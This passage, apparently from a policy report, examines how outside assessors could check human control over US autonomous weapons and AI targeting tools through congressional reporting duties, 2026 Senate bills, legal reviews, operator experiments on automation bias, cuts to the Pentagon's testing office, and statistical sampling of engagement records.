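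*Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system in its own right. That change alone would not bring Maven under the senior review, because the newly defined weapon would still be semi-autonomous as long as an officer formally approved each target, even if the officer never rejected one.

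The exemption for defensive weapons also depends on a claim about human control. The directive defines an operator-supervised weapon as one whose operator can stop an engagement before it causes unacceptable damage. If the operator can't do that, the weapon should have gone to the three officials for review. Under the directive, procurement guidance must require programmes to document why a weapon is exempt, before development and again before fielding. An assessor could use those documents to find out how many weapons skipped the senior review and on what grounds. No report to Congress currently has to include this information.

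### Four lists for Congress

Section 1066 of the U.S. fiscal 2025 defence act, *Reports on approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapon systems*, requires the Secretary of Defense to report to the congressional defence committees by 31 December each year from 2025 to 2029. Each report must list the lethal autonomous weapon systems that senior officials approved under the directive, those that received a waiver, those under review and those that failed to win approval, with dates for the approvals and waivers. The report must be unclassified but may include a classified annex. Despite the section's title, the report doesn't have to cover deployment, including where, how often or under what limits the weapons were used.

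In cases of urgent military need, any of the four officials who take part in the approvals can ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the senior review. The directive doesn't limit how long a waiver can last. Congress required faster notice of waivers in the fiscal 2026 act. U.S. Congress' *Notification of waivers under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09* added section 130g, U.S. Congress' *Notification requirements for waivers issued under Department of Defense guidance*, to title 10 of the United States Code. Section 130g gives the secretary 30 days to tell the committees about a waiver, why the department needed it, what it covers and how long it should last. If the deputy secretary signs a waiver on 5 January, section 1066 alone might leave the committees waiting until 31 December to learn of it. Under section 130g, the secretary must tell them by 4 February, when they may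 still be able to object.

The same act extended the section 1066 lists to legal reviews. A weapon should now appear if the department waived its legal review, if lawyers are still reviewing it, or if it failed the review. A waiver under the directive removes the three officials' duty to verify that a legal review took place, but the military services still have a separate duty to carry one out. The amended law puts these waivers in the same list as waivers of the legal review itself, so committee members can tell them apart only if the department labels each entry.

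The first report was due on 31 December 2025. Section 1066 requires delivery to the committees but does not provide for publication, so the lack of a public report does not prove that the department missed the deadline. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), updated on 26 March, describes the reporting duty but does not indicate whether the department had met it. It also states that senior officials had not publicly confirmed whether the United States was developing lethal autonomous weapons or already had them. A public list of approved weapons would have contradicted that statement, so it seems unlikely that the department had released one by late March. Officials were already reticent in 2023, when a Pentagon spokesperson declined to comment on the review of any particular weapon in DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon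 reviews* (2023). The second report is due at the end of this month.

The list of refused weapons may be the most informative, because it would show whether the review ever stops a weapon. Suppose 70% of the weapons that reach the officials give people adequate control, and the officials approve 95% of those. If they also approve 80% of the inadequate ones, about 73% of approved weapons are adequate, only slightly more than the 70% before the review. If they approve only 20% of the inadequate ones, the figure rises to about 92%. The officials refuse roughly 10% of all weapons in the lenient case and 28% in the strict one. A year with no refusals is harder to interpret, because the officials may be approving everything or the military services may be withdrawing weak proposals before a decision. The number of weapons that services withdrew or officials sent back for changes would help to distinguish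 these explanations, but section 1066 doesn't require it.

### What a legal review covers

The United States has not joined Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which requires its parties to conduct legal reviews. But US policy also requires them, and under Directive 3000.09 they must cover domestic and international law, particularly the law of war.

The lawyers assess a weapon and its expected use before any attack has happened. For example, they might approve a drone that hunts armoured vehicles on the condition that a force uses it for no more than 30 minutes at a time, in open country without civilian traffic. If two years later a unit sends it over a town for three hours, the ministry can still truthfully report that the weapon passed its legal review. The lawyers' conditions are therefore more useful to an assessor than the approval itself, because the assessor can compare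 them with mission orders.

Governments that are open about legal reviews tend to describe the procedure rather than the results. In 2018, for example, Australia gave the expert group in Geneva a paper on how it conducts its reviews. Outsiders can use such a paper to judge whether the lawyers ask sensible questions, but not to learn what they concluded about any weapon. Without revealing designs, a government could also publish how many reviews its lawyers completed in a year, how many ended in conditions or refusal, and how long the reviews took.

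US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memo on 28 September 2026 to speed up the fielding of counter-drone weapons. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, lawyers should finish their legal reviews of these weapons within 10 days of receiving the required information. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reported a corrected version in November, so an assessor would need to note which version applied to each review. Many counter-drone weapons probably qualify for the defensive exemption, which would make the legal review one of the few checks left before fielding, along with testing and a safety review.

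Ten days may be plenty of time to review an interceptor much like one that lawyers have already cleared, but it seems short for a weapon with new target-recognition software. Much depends on what counts as "required information", because the ten days begin only when the lawyers have it. The memo's rules on refusals may matter more than the deadline. An official who rejects a request has to sign an explanation and send it to a joint task force, and ExecutiveGov mentions no such requirement for approvals, so officials who are short of time may find it easier to approve.

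### The bills of 2026

Several senators proposed wider reporting duties in 2026. Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, or HALO Act. Mark Kelly of Arizona introduced S. 4682, the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*. Chris Coons and Jack Reed, senior Democrats on defence, introduced the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*. The table compares the main reports these bills would require with the two the law already requires.

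| Measure | How often | Contents | Readers | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 1066 (law) | Yearly | Weapons approved, waived, under review or refused | Defence committees | 2029 |
| Section 130g (law) | Within 30 days of a waiver | Reason, weapon and expected duration | Defence committees | None |
| HALO Act, section 9(c) | Every six months | Fielded systems that the department cannot certify, with reasons and a plan | Armed services, intelligence and judiciary committees | None |
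| Kelly's S. 4682 | First within a year, then every six months | Weapons in development or service; steps taken to comply | Defence committees | Six years after enactment |
| Coons-Reed bill | Yearly | "Administration" of the bill's rules | Defence committees | 2037 |

Schiff's bill comes closest to a compliance assessment. The department would have to judge its fielded systems against written requirements and list the ones it could not certify, along with the requirements they failed and the justification for keeping them in service. The bill also requires records of target selection and operators' actions detailed enough to check compliance after an engagement. A separate report every six months would assess how well human oversight worked in significant operations. But all the reports would go to committees, and the department would be judging itself. The section 9(c) report would not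 have to explain why the department certified the other systems, so an empty list could mean either that every system complied or that the department checked very little.

Some wording in the HALO Act would also weaken it as a check on human control. The department would identify an accountable commander for each "engagement or class of engagements", defined as the highest-ranking officer with command authority over the system. One general could therefore be accountable for three days of strikes without having considered any of them individually. Another clause exempts a system from most of the bill's requirements, including the rules on design and senior approval, if its sole purpose and outcome is to identify potential targets. This exemption might cover a tool like Lavender.

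The bill's first check of systems already in use could also tempt a secretary to attest to compliance despite a failure. He would have to stop using any system that he could not attest was compliant, yet the accompanying plan is supposed to include any justification for continued use. If the requirement to stop prevails, admitting a failure would mean losing the weapon at once, perhaps in the middle of a war.

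Kelly's bill gives more of the checking to an official outside the weapon programmes. Before the department fielded a weapon that selects and engages targets without human supervision, its director of operational test and evaluation would have to certify that the weapon allowed for "ultimate human responsibility". The director, whose office faces a proposed budget cut of two-thirds, would also post testing standards on a public website, including benchmarks for how well people and machines work together. But the bill requires ways to intervene in an attack only "when appropriate given system design". A manufacturer that designed a drone with no recall link could argue that intervention was not appropriate for that design.

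The Coons-Reed bill would make each verification of a weapon valid for three years, which deals with the problem of approvals that never expire. It would also extend the same kind of review to AI capabilities. Its definition of "appropriate levels of human judgment" has two levels for weapons, but these describe how much danger a malfunction would pose to people, not what a person has to know or do. For a weapon deployed in a real conflict, an official could put off an updated legal review for more than a year. The bill also lets the department decide almost all of the yearly report's contents, so a report on the "administration" of the rules could consist of meeting dates and staff numbers.

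This approach has nevertheless advanced furthest. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the fiscal 2027 defence act includes language that largely follows Coons and Reed, along with substantial parts of Kelly's bill. The committee finished the draft in June with the support of its Republican majority.

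The act has stalled. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026), the House passed its version on 22 July by 216 votes to 212, but the Senate has not taken up its own since a procedural vote failed on 14 July. Committee staff were negotiating a compromise in mid-November, and Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* suggests the act was still unsettled in early December. If Congress doesn't finish the act by 3 January 2027, the bills expire and work starts again under Democratic control, with Reed in line to chair the Senate committee. But the existing duties under sections 1066 and 130g would continue.

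### When the standard changes

All of this evidence depends on a standard that the Pentagon can rewrite. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, ordered an update of Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year after that. As of early December no new version appears to be public, though an unpublished one may exist. The memorandum also provides for a classified annex, so citizens may be unable to read part of the standard even after the update.

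The memorandum defines "controllability" as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". Corrective action could mean stopping a strike in time or fixing the software the following week. If the new directive used this definition, an assessor would have to ask which the department meant.

Senator Gallego (2026), an Arizona Democrat, wrote to Hegseth a week after the order about the risks of a rapid rewrite. He asked how the department would limit the danger if the new version sped up fielding, shortened testing or left commanders and operators less able to exercise judgment. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, agrees that the definitions need an update, because people still disagree about what an autonomous weapon is.

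Changing a definition in the directive would also change the reports to Congress, because both section 1066 and section 130g depend on the directive or its successor. Suppose ten new weapons a year come up for senior review, and a revised directive exempts eight of them. The following year's lists would cover only about two, and Congress would receive no waiver notices for the other eight because they would no longer need waivers. A reader of the lists might conclude that the Pentagon had become more cautious. The committees would know about the revision, since the secretary must notify them of any change to the directive within 30 days and explain it. To show the public its effect, an assessor could judge one year's weapons under both the old and the new rules and publish both results.

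The Pentagon set out six tenets of responsible AI in a 2021 memo, which is less firm than a directive. Alissa Czyz, who directed a review of military AI projects for Congress's audit office, says in KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) that the memo describes what should happen but is not a department instruction. An assessor might therefore find that a project ignored a tenet without breaking a binding rule. Schiff's bill would make the Pentagon's AI ethics principles, as they stood on 1 January 2025, binding for the weapons it covers.

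The Arms Control Association reports that in January 2026 Hegseth told the department to require AI vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models. When the AI company Anthropic rejected contract changes that removed safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons, the Pentagon took coercive action against it. The policy concerns what suppliers may forbid and did not repeal Directive 3000.09. Assessors could previously also look for limits on AI use in contracts, but "any lawful use" leaves only the law and the department's own rules. The law of armed conflict has no express rule on human control, so the directive becomes more important.

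An outside assessor can't test whether officers followed an unpublished standard, even if the standard stays the same. The Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 and has not released the text, although it is unclassified. Britain's Ministry of Defence has been more open about its general rules for AI. In November 2024 it published Joint Service Publication 936, which sets out how the ministry should develop and use AI and makes senior officers responsible for compliance. British citizens can read these rules and notice when they change, but to know whether anyone follows them, they would need the risk assessments that officials complete under the rules, or at least a count of them.

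### Matching weapons to papers

An assessor can learn more from approvals by starting with the weapons in service and looking for the papers that should accompany each one. Under the directive, an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon should generally have an approval, a waiver or a documented exemption, so the assessor can do a simple subtraction:

**weapons in service − approved − waived − exempt = weapons without papers**

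Suppose a force has 40 such weapons in service, of which officials approved 6, waived the review for 1 and documented exemptions for 31. The other 2, which have no documents, may be older than the rules, their documents may have been lost, or the force may have fielded them in breach of the directive. Any of these explanations would be useful to know, and a missing approval is about the strongest evidence that documents alone can provide. The section 1066 lists would include at most 7 of the 40 weapons and neither of the 2 without documents.

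The papers for the other 38 show that officials took a procedural step, but not that a person was in control. One of the approved weapons might be an attack drone whose file shows that trained operators, each supervising one drone, could abort a strike within four seconds. Lawyers cleared it for use in open country. One night an operator is supervising three of these drones when the link to one of them drops over a village. The file is still accurate, but the operator has no control over that drone. The file does give the assessor three conditions to check: an abort time of four seconds, one drone per operator, and use in open country. Test results can show whether the abort time was realistic, and the engagement record can show whether the unit kept to the other two conditions.

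## Evidence from weapon tests and operator experiments

Test results can show whether a claim in an approval file, such as a four-second abort time, holds when people operate the weapon. Armed forces run two main kinds of test. In developmental tests, engineers check a weapon against its specifications, often one component at a time. In operational tests, ordinary troops use the whole system in conditions as close to combat as a test range allows. Operational tests are usually better evidence of control. An abort command may work every time for an engineer, but a corporal who is also answering the radio may send it too late.

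### Time, aborts, lost links and errors

An assessor would look for test results that show how much time operators have left to decide, how often they manage to abort, what the weapon does when it loses contact, and whether operators notice its errors. Much of what testers record, such as range and reliability, has little to do with human control.

Suppose an attack drone displays its chosen target 20 seconds before impact. If an abort takes four seconds to work, the operator has 16 seconds to spot a problem and decide. Testers might find that operators need ten seconds on average, but that one decision in eight takes longer than 16. They should therefore report the share of decisions made in time as well as the average decision time.

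Few tests include enough aborts to show that the failure rate is low. If 20 attempts out of 20 succeed, the true failure rate could still be about 14%, because a command that fails 14% of the time has roughly a 5% chance of working 20 times in a row (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05). To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of aborts fail, testers need about 300 consecutive successes. They would probably have to simulate most of these and check the simulation with a smaller number of live flights.

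Testers can also cut the link and record whether the drone carries on, circles, flies home or destroys itself. Boardman and McNeish note that commanders can program these responses in advance, along with criteria for disabling the weapon or abandoning the attack. If the drone carries on, the operator can no longer abort the attack, and control depends entirely on those settings. Testers then have to check whether the drone stayed inside its area and stopped when the criteria were met.

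The simplest way to find out whether operators notice errors is to plant some.

### Catching 270 errors out of 300

Imagine that testers show operators 300 deliberately wrong recommendations and the operators reject 270, or 90%. Another 300 would probably give a slightly different figure, so the assessor should publish a range. A simple formula gives the margin for a 95% interval:

**margin = 1.96 × √(0.90 × 0.10 ÷ 300) ≈ 0.034**

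The margin of error is 3.4 percentage points either way. The Wilson method, which works better for rates near 0% or 100%, gives an interval of about 86% to 93%. If the force's standard were 90%, the assessor could not say with confidence whether these operators met it.

Both calculations treat the 300 decisions as independent. If ten operators each made 30 of them, and some operators are much more careful than others, the test provides less information than 300 independent decisions would. With a modest correlation of 0.1 between decisions by the same person, it provides only as much information as about 77 independent decisions, and the interval widens to roughly 81% to 95%. Thirty operators deciding ten cases each would be a better test.

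The assessor also needs to know how often operators accept correct recommendations, since an operator who rejected everything would score 100% on the planted errors. Suppose operators reject 90% of the planted errors, and the test also includes 700 correct recommendations. Operators who accept 630 of these are distinguishing correct recommendations from errors fairly well, but those who accept only 70 are rejecting 90% of the correct recommendations too, which is no better than rejecting at random.

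Rejecting a recommendation isn't always the cautious choice either. In 1988 the US warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) reports that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected that identification under extreme stress.

The proportion of planted errors also affects how closely operators check the software. Operators who meet 300 errors in 1,000 cases soon learn to be suspicious. If the software they use at work is wrong once in 100 cases, they may stop checking for errors. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation of varying accuracy. A test with many errors may therefore make operators look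 more vigilant than they are at work, and the difference may grow as the software improves.

### Experiments with civilians, cadets and soldiers

Researchers have run similar tests outside weapon programmes. The largest, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), surveyed about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. They then usually received advice, right or wrong at random, that was described as coming from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. Participants who received advice changed their answers 23% of the time. They did so slightly more often in the harder rounds, but those rounds combined time limits with obscured images, so the effect of time pressure alone is unclear. People with moderate knowledge and experience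 of AI relied on it more than novices or the best informed did.

The 23% figure does not measure automation bias, because changing an answer is sensible when the advice is right. Kahn and colleagues came closer to measuring it in 2025, when they gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were aged 25 or under and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the aircraft for themselves, the cadets followed wrong AI advice an estimated 8.3% of the time and the civilians 18.2%, after adjusting for differences such as age and practice scores. The cadets were also nearly twice as likely to change their answers when told the adviser had been extensively tested as when told it was still in testing.

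The gap may not come from military training. The cadets were already much better at the task, scoring 77% in practice against 52% for the civilians, who did barely better than chance. The adjustment may not have removed all of that advantage. The two surveys also took place three years apart.

Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% of trials and civilians in 45.1%. These figures probably overstate people's distrust of the software. The paper describes analyzing only cases where the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, but the cadets' total of 516 trials is about what one would expect if every easy round with AI advice were included (236 cadets × 5 rounds × 4/9 ≈ 524). If they were all included, a cadet who identified an aircraft correctly, learned that the AI agreed and kept the answer would count as having rejected correct advice. The same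 mistake in a compliance assessment could count officers as rejecting correct advice when they had agreed with it.

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky, found that serving military personnel distrusted AI, a tendency known as algorithm aversion. The researchers built a replica of a real AI targeting system and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Shereshevsky explains in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the intelligence came from human officers than from software, especially if the strike would cause heavy collateral damage. The gap disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The researchers found no automation bias, though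 Shereshevsky warns that this is one study with clear limitations.

This is good evidence that soldiers don't automatically defer to machines. It is weaker evidence that they exercise control, because people can trust software less than a colleague and still approve bad targets from both. The extra detail improved people's judgment if it raised approvals only of sound targets, but if it also raised approvals of unsound ones, it only made the software more persuasive. An assessor would need separate approval rates for sound and unsound targets to tell which happened.

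*The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports an Australian experiment with 54 trainee officers and then another 27. Each trainee played a gunner protecting a patrol, watched 12 clips in which a stranger appeared with a firearm, a camera or a phone, and decided whether to shoot. Some clips had correct labels like those that AI software adds to video, some had wrong labels and some had none. The first group saw clear images and chose correctly 77.6% of the time, while the second saw blurred images and chose correctly 69.4% of the time. The labels had no statistically significant effect in either group.

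Wrong labels did not mislead the trainees, which is reassuring, but correct labels did not help them either, and they needed help. In the researchers' model, the chance of a correct decision about a wrongly labeled stranger in military clothing in the clear clips was 94% if the stranger held a rifle and 32% if the stranger held an unusually shaped camera. About two-thirds of trainees would therefore have shot the person with the camera. Correct labels did not change these chances.

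Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the trainees hesitated to fire. They report that in the clear clips, trainees were right 96.1% of the time when they should have held fire and 68.9% of the time when they should have shot. But half the clips called for each choice, so those rates would give an overall score of 82.5%, and the trainees scored 77.6%. The figures do match that score if 96.1% of the trainees' decisions to hold fire and 68.9% of their decisions to shoot were correct. In that case, they fired in about two-thirds of the clips when only half called for it, which means they were too quick to shoot, and an assessor who confused the two kinds of percentage would recommend the wrong training.

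The experiment was also so small that it could have missed a large effect. With blurred images, the model's estimate for the rifle was 87% correct with a wrong label and 70% with no label, but this 17-percentage-point difference was not statistically significant.

Other experiments found that machines influence people more. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* describes two in which random advice from a robot reduced participants' accuracy by about 20%. Participants were less willing to change their minds after identifying someone as a civilian ally than as an enemy, so people may resist wrong advice to kill more readily than wrong advice to hold fire.

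Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025), in *Robots in the moral loop*, studied 62 American military cadets who had worked with either a robot or a human adviser for three months. The cadets then had to choose how many soldiers and civilians to sacrifice in an imaginary war. When the adviser recommended minimising total deaths, which meant sacrificing the civilians, 20 of the 41 cadets with a robot changed their answers, as did 10 of the 21 with a human. Of those 30 cadets, 28 changed again when the adviser recommended protecting civilians. The study had no comparison group without advice, so some cadets might have changed their answers anyway. The dilemma had no correct answer, so a test based on planted errors would miss this kind of influence.

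Some of the disagreement between experiments probably comes from who took part. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies, from many fields, that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine recruited online workers for tasks in which they had no stake or expertise. The evidence for bias was much weaker, or absent, when experts did tasks from their own jobs. The cadets and the Israeli personnel fit this pattern reasonably well. An assessor should test the officers who use a system, on the cases they normally handle, rather than apply a figure from a general survey to a targeting unit.

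### Fatigue, tempo, updates and the enemy

Even a well-designed test with the right officers usually takes place when they are rested. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* describes an experiment on detecting undersea threats with software that pointed out possible targets. Fatigue did not reduce participants' detection performance when they had the software, but it made them more confident in their false alarms. A test that recorded only accuracy would have missed this effect, which matters because an officer who feels sure is less likely to ask a colleague to check.

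Combat tempo is also hard to reproduce. Shereshevsky gives the example of a human process that finds 100 lawful targets in a year and an AI system that finds 50 in a day. If each target needs eight minutes of checks, one officer can just about handle 50 in a day but not 150. Testers could vary the number of cases per shift and record the number at which operators begin to miss errors. The assessor could then compare that limit with the force's real workloads.

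Experiments on individuals also leave out the effect of orders, so an officer could do very well in one and still approve targets on weak evidence because the unit's rules allowed it. Kahn and colleagues point out that if procedures call for more trust in an algorithm than its accuracy warrants, the results can be bad even when no individual shows automation bias. They think Lavender fits this pattern, because they consider the early reports of reviews lasting seconds probably wrong and attribute the system's use to the confidence levels that commanders accepted.

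*Designing Lawful Military AI* (Assaad and Dorsey, 2025) points out that a test result goes out of date when the software changes, and also when people start using the same tool for something else. Maven began as a tool for analysing video, and operators later adapted it for targeting. A test of how well analysts spotted vehicles in video would not show how well officers judge a list of recommended strikes.

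Continued testing is the remedy, but Pentagon rules only partly provide for it. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit office, reported in December 2025 that repeated testing, regular user feedback and similar practices were largely missing from the department's policies for the procurement routes that account for most weapons spending. Its policies for buying software covered these practices somewhat better. The Navy rejected a recommendation that test plans set out how to obtain continuing feedback, according to *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities*. Such feedback can show testers that officers have started clicking past a warning.

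If the enemy adapts, the errors in battle are no longer a random sample. Suppose that 280 of the 300 planted errors are ordinary ones and 20 involve decoys. The operators catch 266 of the ordinary errors, or 95%, but only 4 of the decoy errors, or 20%. The total is still 270 catches, or 90%. If the enemy discovers this weakness and uses decoys until they cause 80% of the software's errors, the operators will catch only about 35% of all errors, even though neither the operators nor the software has changed. Assaad and Dorsey doubt that any simulation can fully reproduce the changing conditions of battle. Testers can at least break down results by type of error and ask a team playing the enemy to look for the worst type.

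### The Pentagon's test office

Weapon tests and operator experiments require people with the time and skill to design them and question the results. In the United States, the military services run their own tests, and the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation oversees testing for the major programmes. According to a letter from lawmakers to Hegseth published by the Office of Senator Warren (2026), Congress created the office in 1983 after scandals over weapons such as the M16 rifle, which malfunctioned in Vietnam. Kelly's bill would require the office's director to certify some autonomous weapons.

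In May 2025 Hegseth ordered a reorganisation that cut the Pentagon's testing office from 126 authorised civilian posts to 30. Some of the original posts were vacant. Before the order the office had 82 civilian and 12 military staff, according to a defence official quoted in Defense News' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader*. Hegseth argued that the office had redundant and non-essential functions that slowed the fielding of weapons, and the department expected to save more than $300 million a year. By January 2026 the office was back up to 45 posts, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026).

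The number of weapons programmes the office oversees also fell, from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025. Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that the reasons included completed tests, cancellations, mergers and the office deciding that oversight was no longer necessary. Even with the shorter list, there are now about 3.8 programmes for each authorised civilian post, compared with 2.1 before the staffing cut.

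GAO found that the changes had streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity for oversight. Staff told the auditors that they had taken on more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both. They also lost access to test data for about two months when work stopped on a support contract, and they had less secure workspace for classified material. Defense News reports that the gaps in expertise included electronic warfare, which covers jamming. Testers need that expertise to judge whether they have cut a drone's link realistically.

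Some weapons may avoid this scrutiny altogether. In February 2026 the office oversaw only 15 of about 110 programmes on a fast-track procurement route, and its staff feared that the services could use such routes to avoid operational tests. GAO concluded that the cuts made it more likely that troops would receive weapons with undocumented shortfalls. It did not identify a weapon where this had happened, and its findings cover weapons in general rather than autonomous ones. Assessors may therefore see few reported problems in a given year only because fewer people were looking for them.

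Citizens can also see less of what the office finds. According to the lawmakers' letter, all of the office's unclassified annual reports had disappeared from its website by 31 July 2026. The lawmakers urged Hegseth to restore them. The legal passage they quoted requires the director to give Congress an unclassified version of any restricted report, but it does not require the Pentagon to post that version online.

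## Evidence from records of actual use

An assessor needs engagement records to find out what operators did over the past year, because tests show only what they can do on a range. These records also cover the routine engagements that no court or journalist will look into.

### What a record has to contain

A record is good enough if a reader who was not there can work out what the responsible person knew, what they could have done and what they did. Records for autonomous weapons and decision-support systems need the same fields, but the contents differ because the main human decision comes before launch with a weapon and after the recommendation with decision-support software.

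| Field | Autonomous weapon | Decision-support system |
|---|---|---|
| System | Software version, target profile, settings | Software version, data sources, confidence threshold |
| Limits | Mission order with area, duration, target types and number of attacks | Required checks and no-strike list in force at that moment |
| Information shown | Maps and intelligence the commander saw before launch, with dates; any live display | The officer's screen, including scores and warnings |
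| System's output | Flight path, sensor data, objects it considered attacking | Every recommendation, including those officers rejected or never opened |
| Person's actions | Launch, changes to the limits, attempted aborts | Sources opened, decision, reasons, edits |
| Times | Launch, loss and return of the link, target choice, impact | Display, opening of each source, decision, strike |
| People | Commander and operator, their powers, weapons per operator | Approving officer, their powers, cases in the shift |
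| Result | What the weapon hit | What the force later learned about the target |

Designers of civilian software have drawn up similar lists. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) describes a design for networks of AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks by themselves. The design treats a human decision as evidence in its own right. Its record includes who approved an action, their authority to do so, the information they had, what they decided and when, and any changes they made.

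Lawmakers have been less thorough about requiring records of the information shown to operators. Kelly's bill in the U.S. Senate would require records of target selection data, decision logic and operators' actions "to the maximum extent practicable". Schiff's HALO Act, also before the U.S. Senate, would require much the same without that qualification. Neither bill lists the contents of the operator's screen among the required records. Suppose a force's database contains a report that a family moved into a building at noon, but the targeting software displays the report only under a second tab. A reader who has only the database and the time of approval will probably conclude that the officer ignored a warning. A record of the screen would show that the officer never opened the tab, and the reader may then blame the software's design instead.

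An approval also has to match the action that followed. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) examines an invented firm's claim that a person approves every external email its AI agent sends. For one email, the log contains a click on a confirmation button, but the firm's authorisation server holds no approval for that recipient and attachment, so the email breaks the firm's policy. In a military case, an officer might approve a strike on a warehouse at 11:00. At 11:20 the software adjusts the coordinates, and the bomb hits the building next door. A log entry that reads "approved, 11:00" would look complete, but the assessor could detect the mismatch only if the approval included the coordinates, the munition and an expiry time.

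Clock errors can also distort these records. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the American policy group ARI, proposes a legal minimum of five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal engagement, with waivers for commanders and an exclusion for time-critical defences. Suppose the targeting server records when it displays a target, and the operator's console records the approval. If the operator approves after four seconds but the console's clock is three seconds ahead of the server's, the records will show seven seconds, and the decision will appear to meet the minimum.

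"Decision logic" may be the hardest item to store. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers of AI agents log reasoning traces, including plans the agent rejected. The image-recognition software in a drone may produce only scores, with no reasoning to log. A force can instead save the sensor data and a copy of the exact software version, so engineers can rerun the engagement and test what would have changed the result.

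### What forces store and what they lose

Little is publicly known about logging in fielded weapons. The physicist Jürgen Altmann writes in *Verification Is Possible* (2024) that armed forces routinely record their remote-control attacks. This is plausible because the operator's video already passes through a console, but he does not describe what the recordings contain. A video of the target would not show which other sources the operator consulted.

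Even less is public about decision-support software. If Lavender recorded when each name appeared and when it was approved, the Israeli military could check the officers' figure of about 20 seconds per name against its own data.

Schiff's bill would require a yearly report to Congress on missing infrastructure for traceability and forensics, which suggests that he expects gaps in American systems. Newer weapons may have fewer of them. According to the Lieber Institute's *Compliance by Design II*, American software companies are developing monitors that check a system while it runs, and data pipelines that auditors can follow from simulation to flight. These tools will help an assessor of human control only if they also record the operator's part in each engagement.

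Some records are lost in combat. A munition destroys its own memory when it explodes, and jamming prevents it from sending data to the control station first. Suppose the enemy jams an attack drone's link in minute 14 of its flight, and the drone chooses a target in minute 17. The control station has the launch order, the limits and 14 minutes of flight data, but no record of the target choice. Altmann suggests that a weapon that destroys itself should send its data to the control station immediately before the attack, but it can do so only if the link still works.

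The engagements without records are often the ones where human control is most doubtful, because jamming removes both the record and the operator's ability to intervene.

An adversary sometimes has the missing data. *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger* (Kallenborn, 2025) points out that investigators can recover flight logs, images and video from downed drones. If a drone seems to have no means of receiving commands, that is strong evidence that it operated autonomously. Encryption and self-destruct devices limit this method, and recovered drones are unrepresentative, since most crashed or failed to explode. Still, a force has less reason to falsify its own copy of a log if an adversary might publish another.

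### Checking 300 engagements out of 12,000

An assessor can rarely read every record, but can judge a random sample against the force's standard. For example, if a force had 12,000 engagements in a year, counted under a published rule, the assessor might draw 300 at random. The sample must come from the full list, because if units chose the 300, the result would describe only the engagements they were willing to show.

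If none of the 300 fails, the year's failure rate could still be above zero. The upper 95% bound is the rate at which a clean sample would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

**upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099**

If a ministry finds no failures in a sample of 300 from 12,000 engagements, it should report that there were probably no more than about 119 failures, or about 1%, rather than that there were none. This percentage hardly depends on the total number of engagements. If there were 120,000, the same sample result would still give about 1%, but that would allow for nearly 1,200 failures.

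If six of the 300 fail, the estimate is 2%, or 240 engagements. The Wilson method gives a 95% range of about 0.9% to 4.3%, or roughly 110 to 515 engagements. If nine fail the following year, the increase could easily be chance, even though a newspaper could correctly report that the estimated rate rose by half. Halving the width of the range would take about four times as many records.

The assessor also learns very little about rare systems from a single sample. Suppose 10,800 of the engagements involved targeting software, 1,080 involved ships' automatic guns and 120 involved attack drones. A random sample of 300 would include about three drone engagements, and three successes out of three are compatible with a failure rate of up to 63%. The assessor should sample each type separately, as in this invented example.

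| System type | Engagements | Sampled | Failures | Rate | Estimated failures in the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeting software | 10,800 | 150 | 2 | 1.3% | 144 |
| Ships' automatic guns | 1,080 | 60 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
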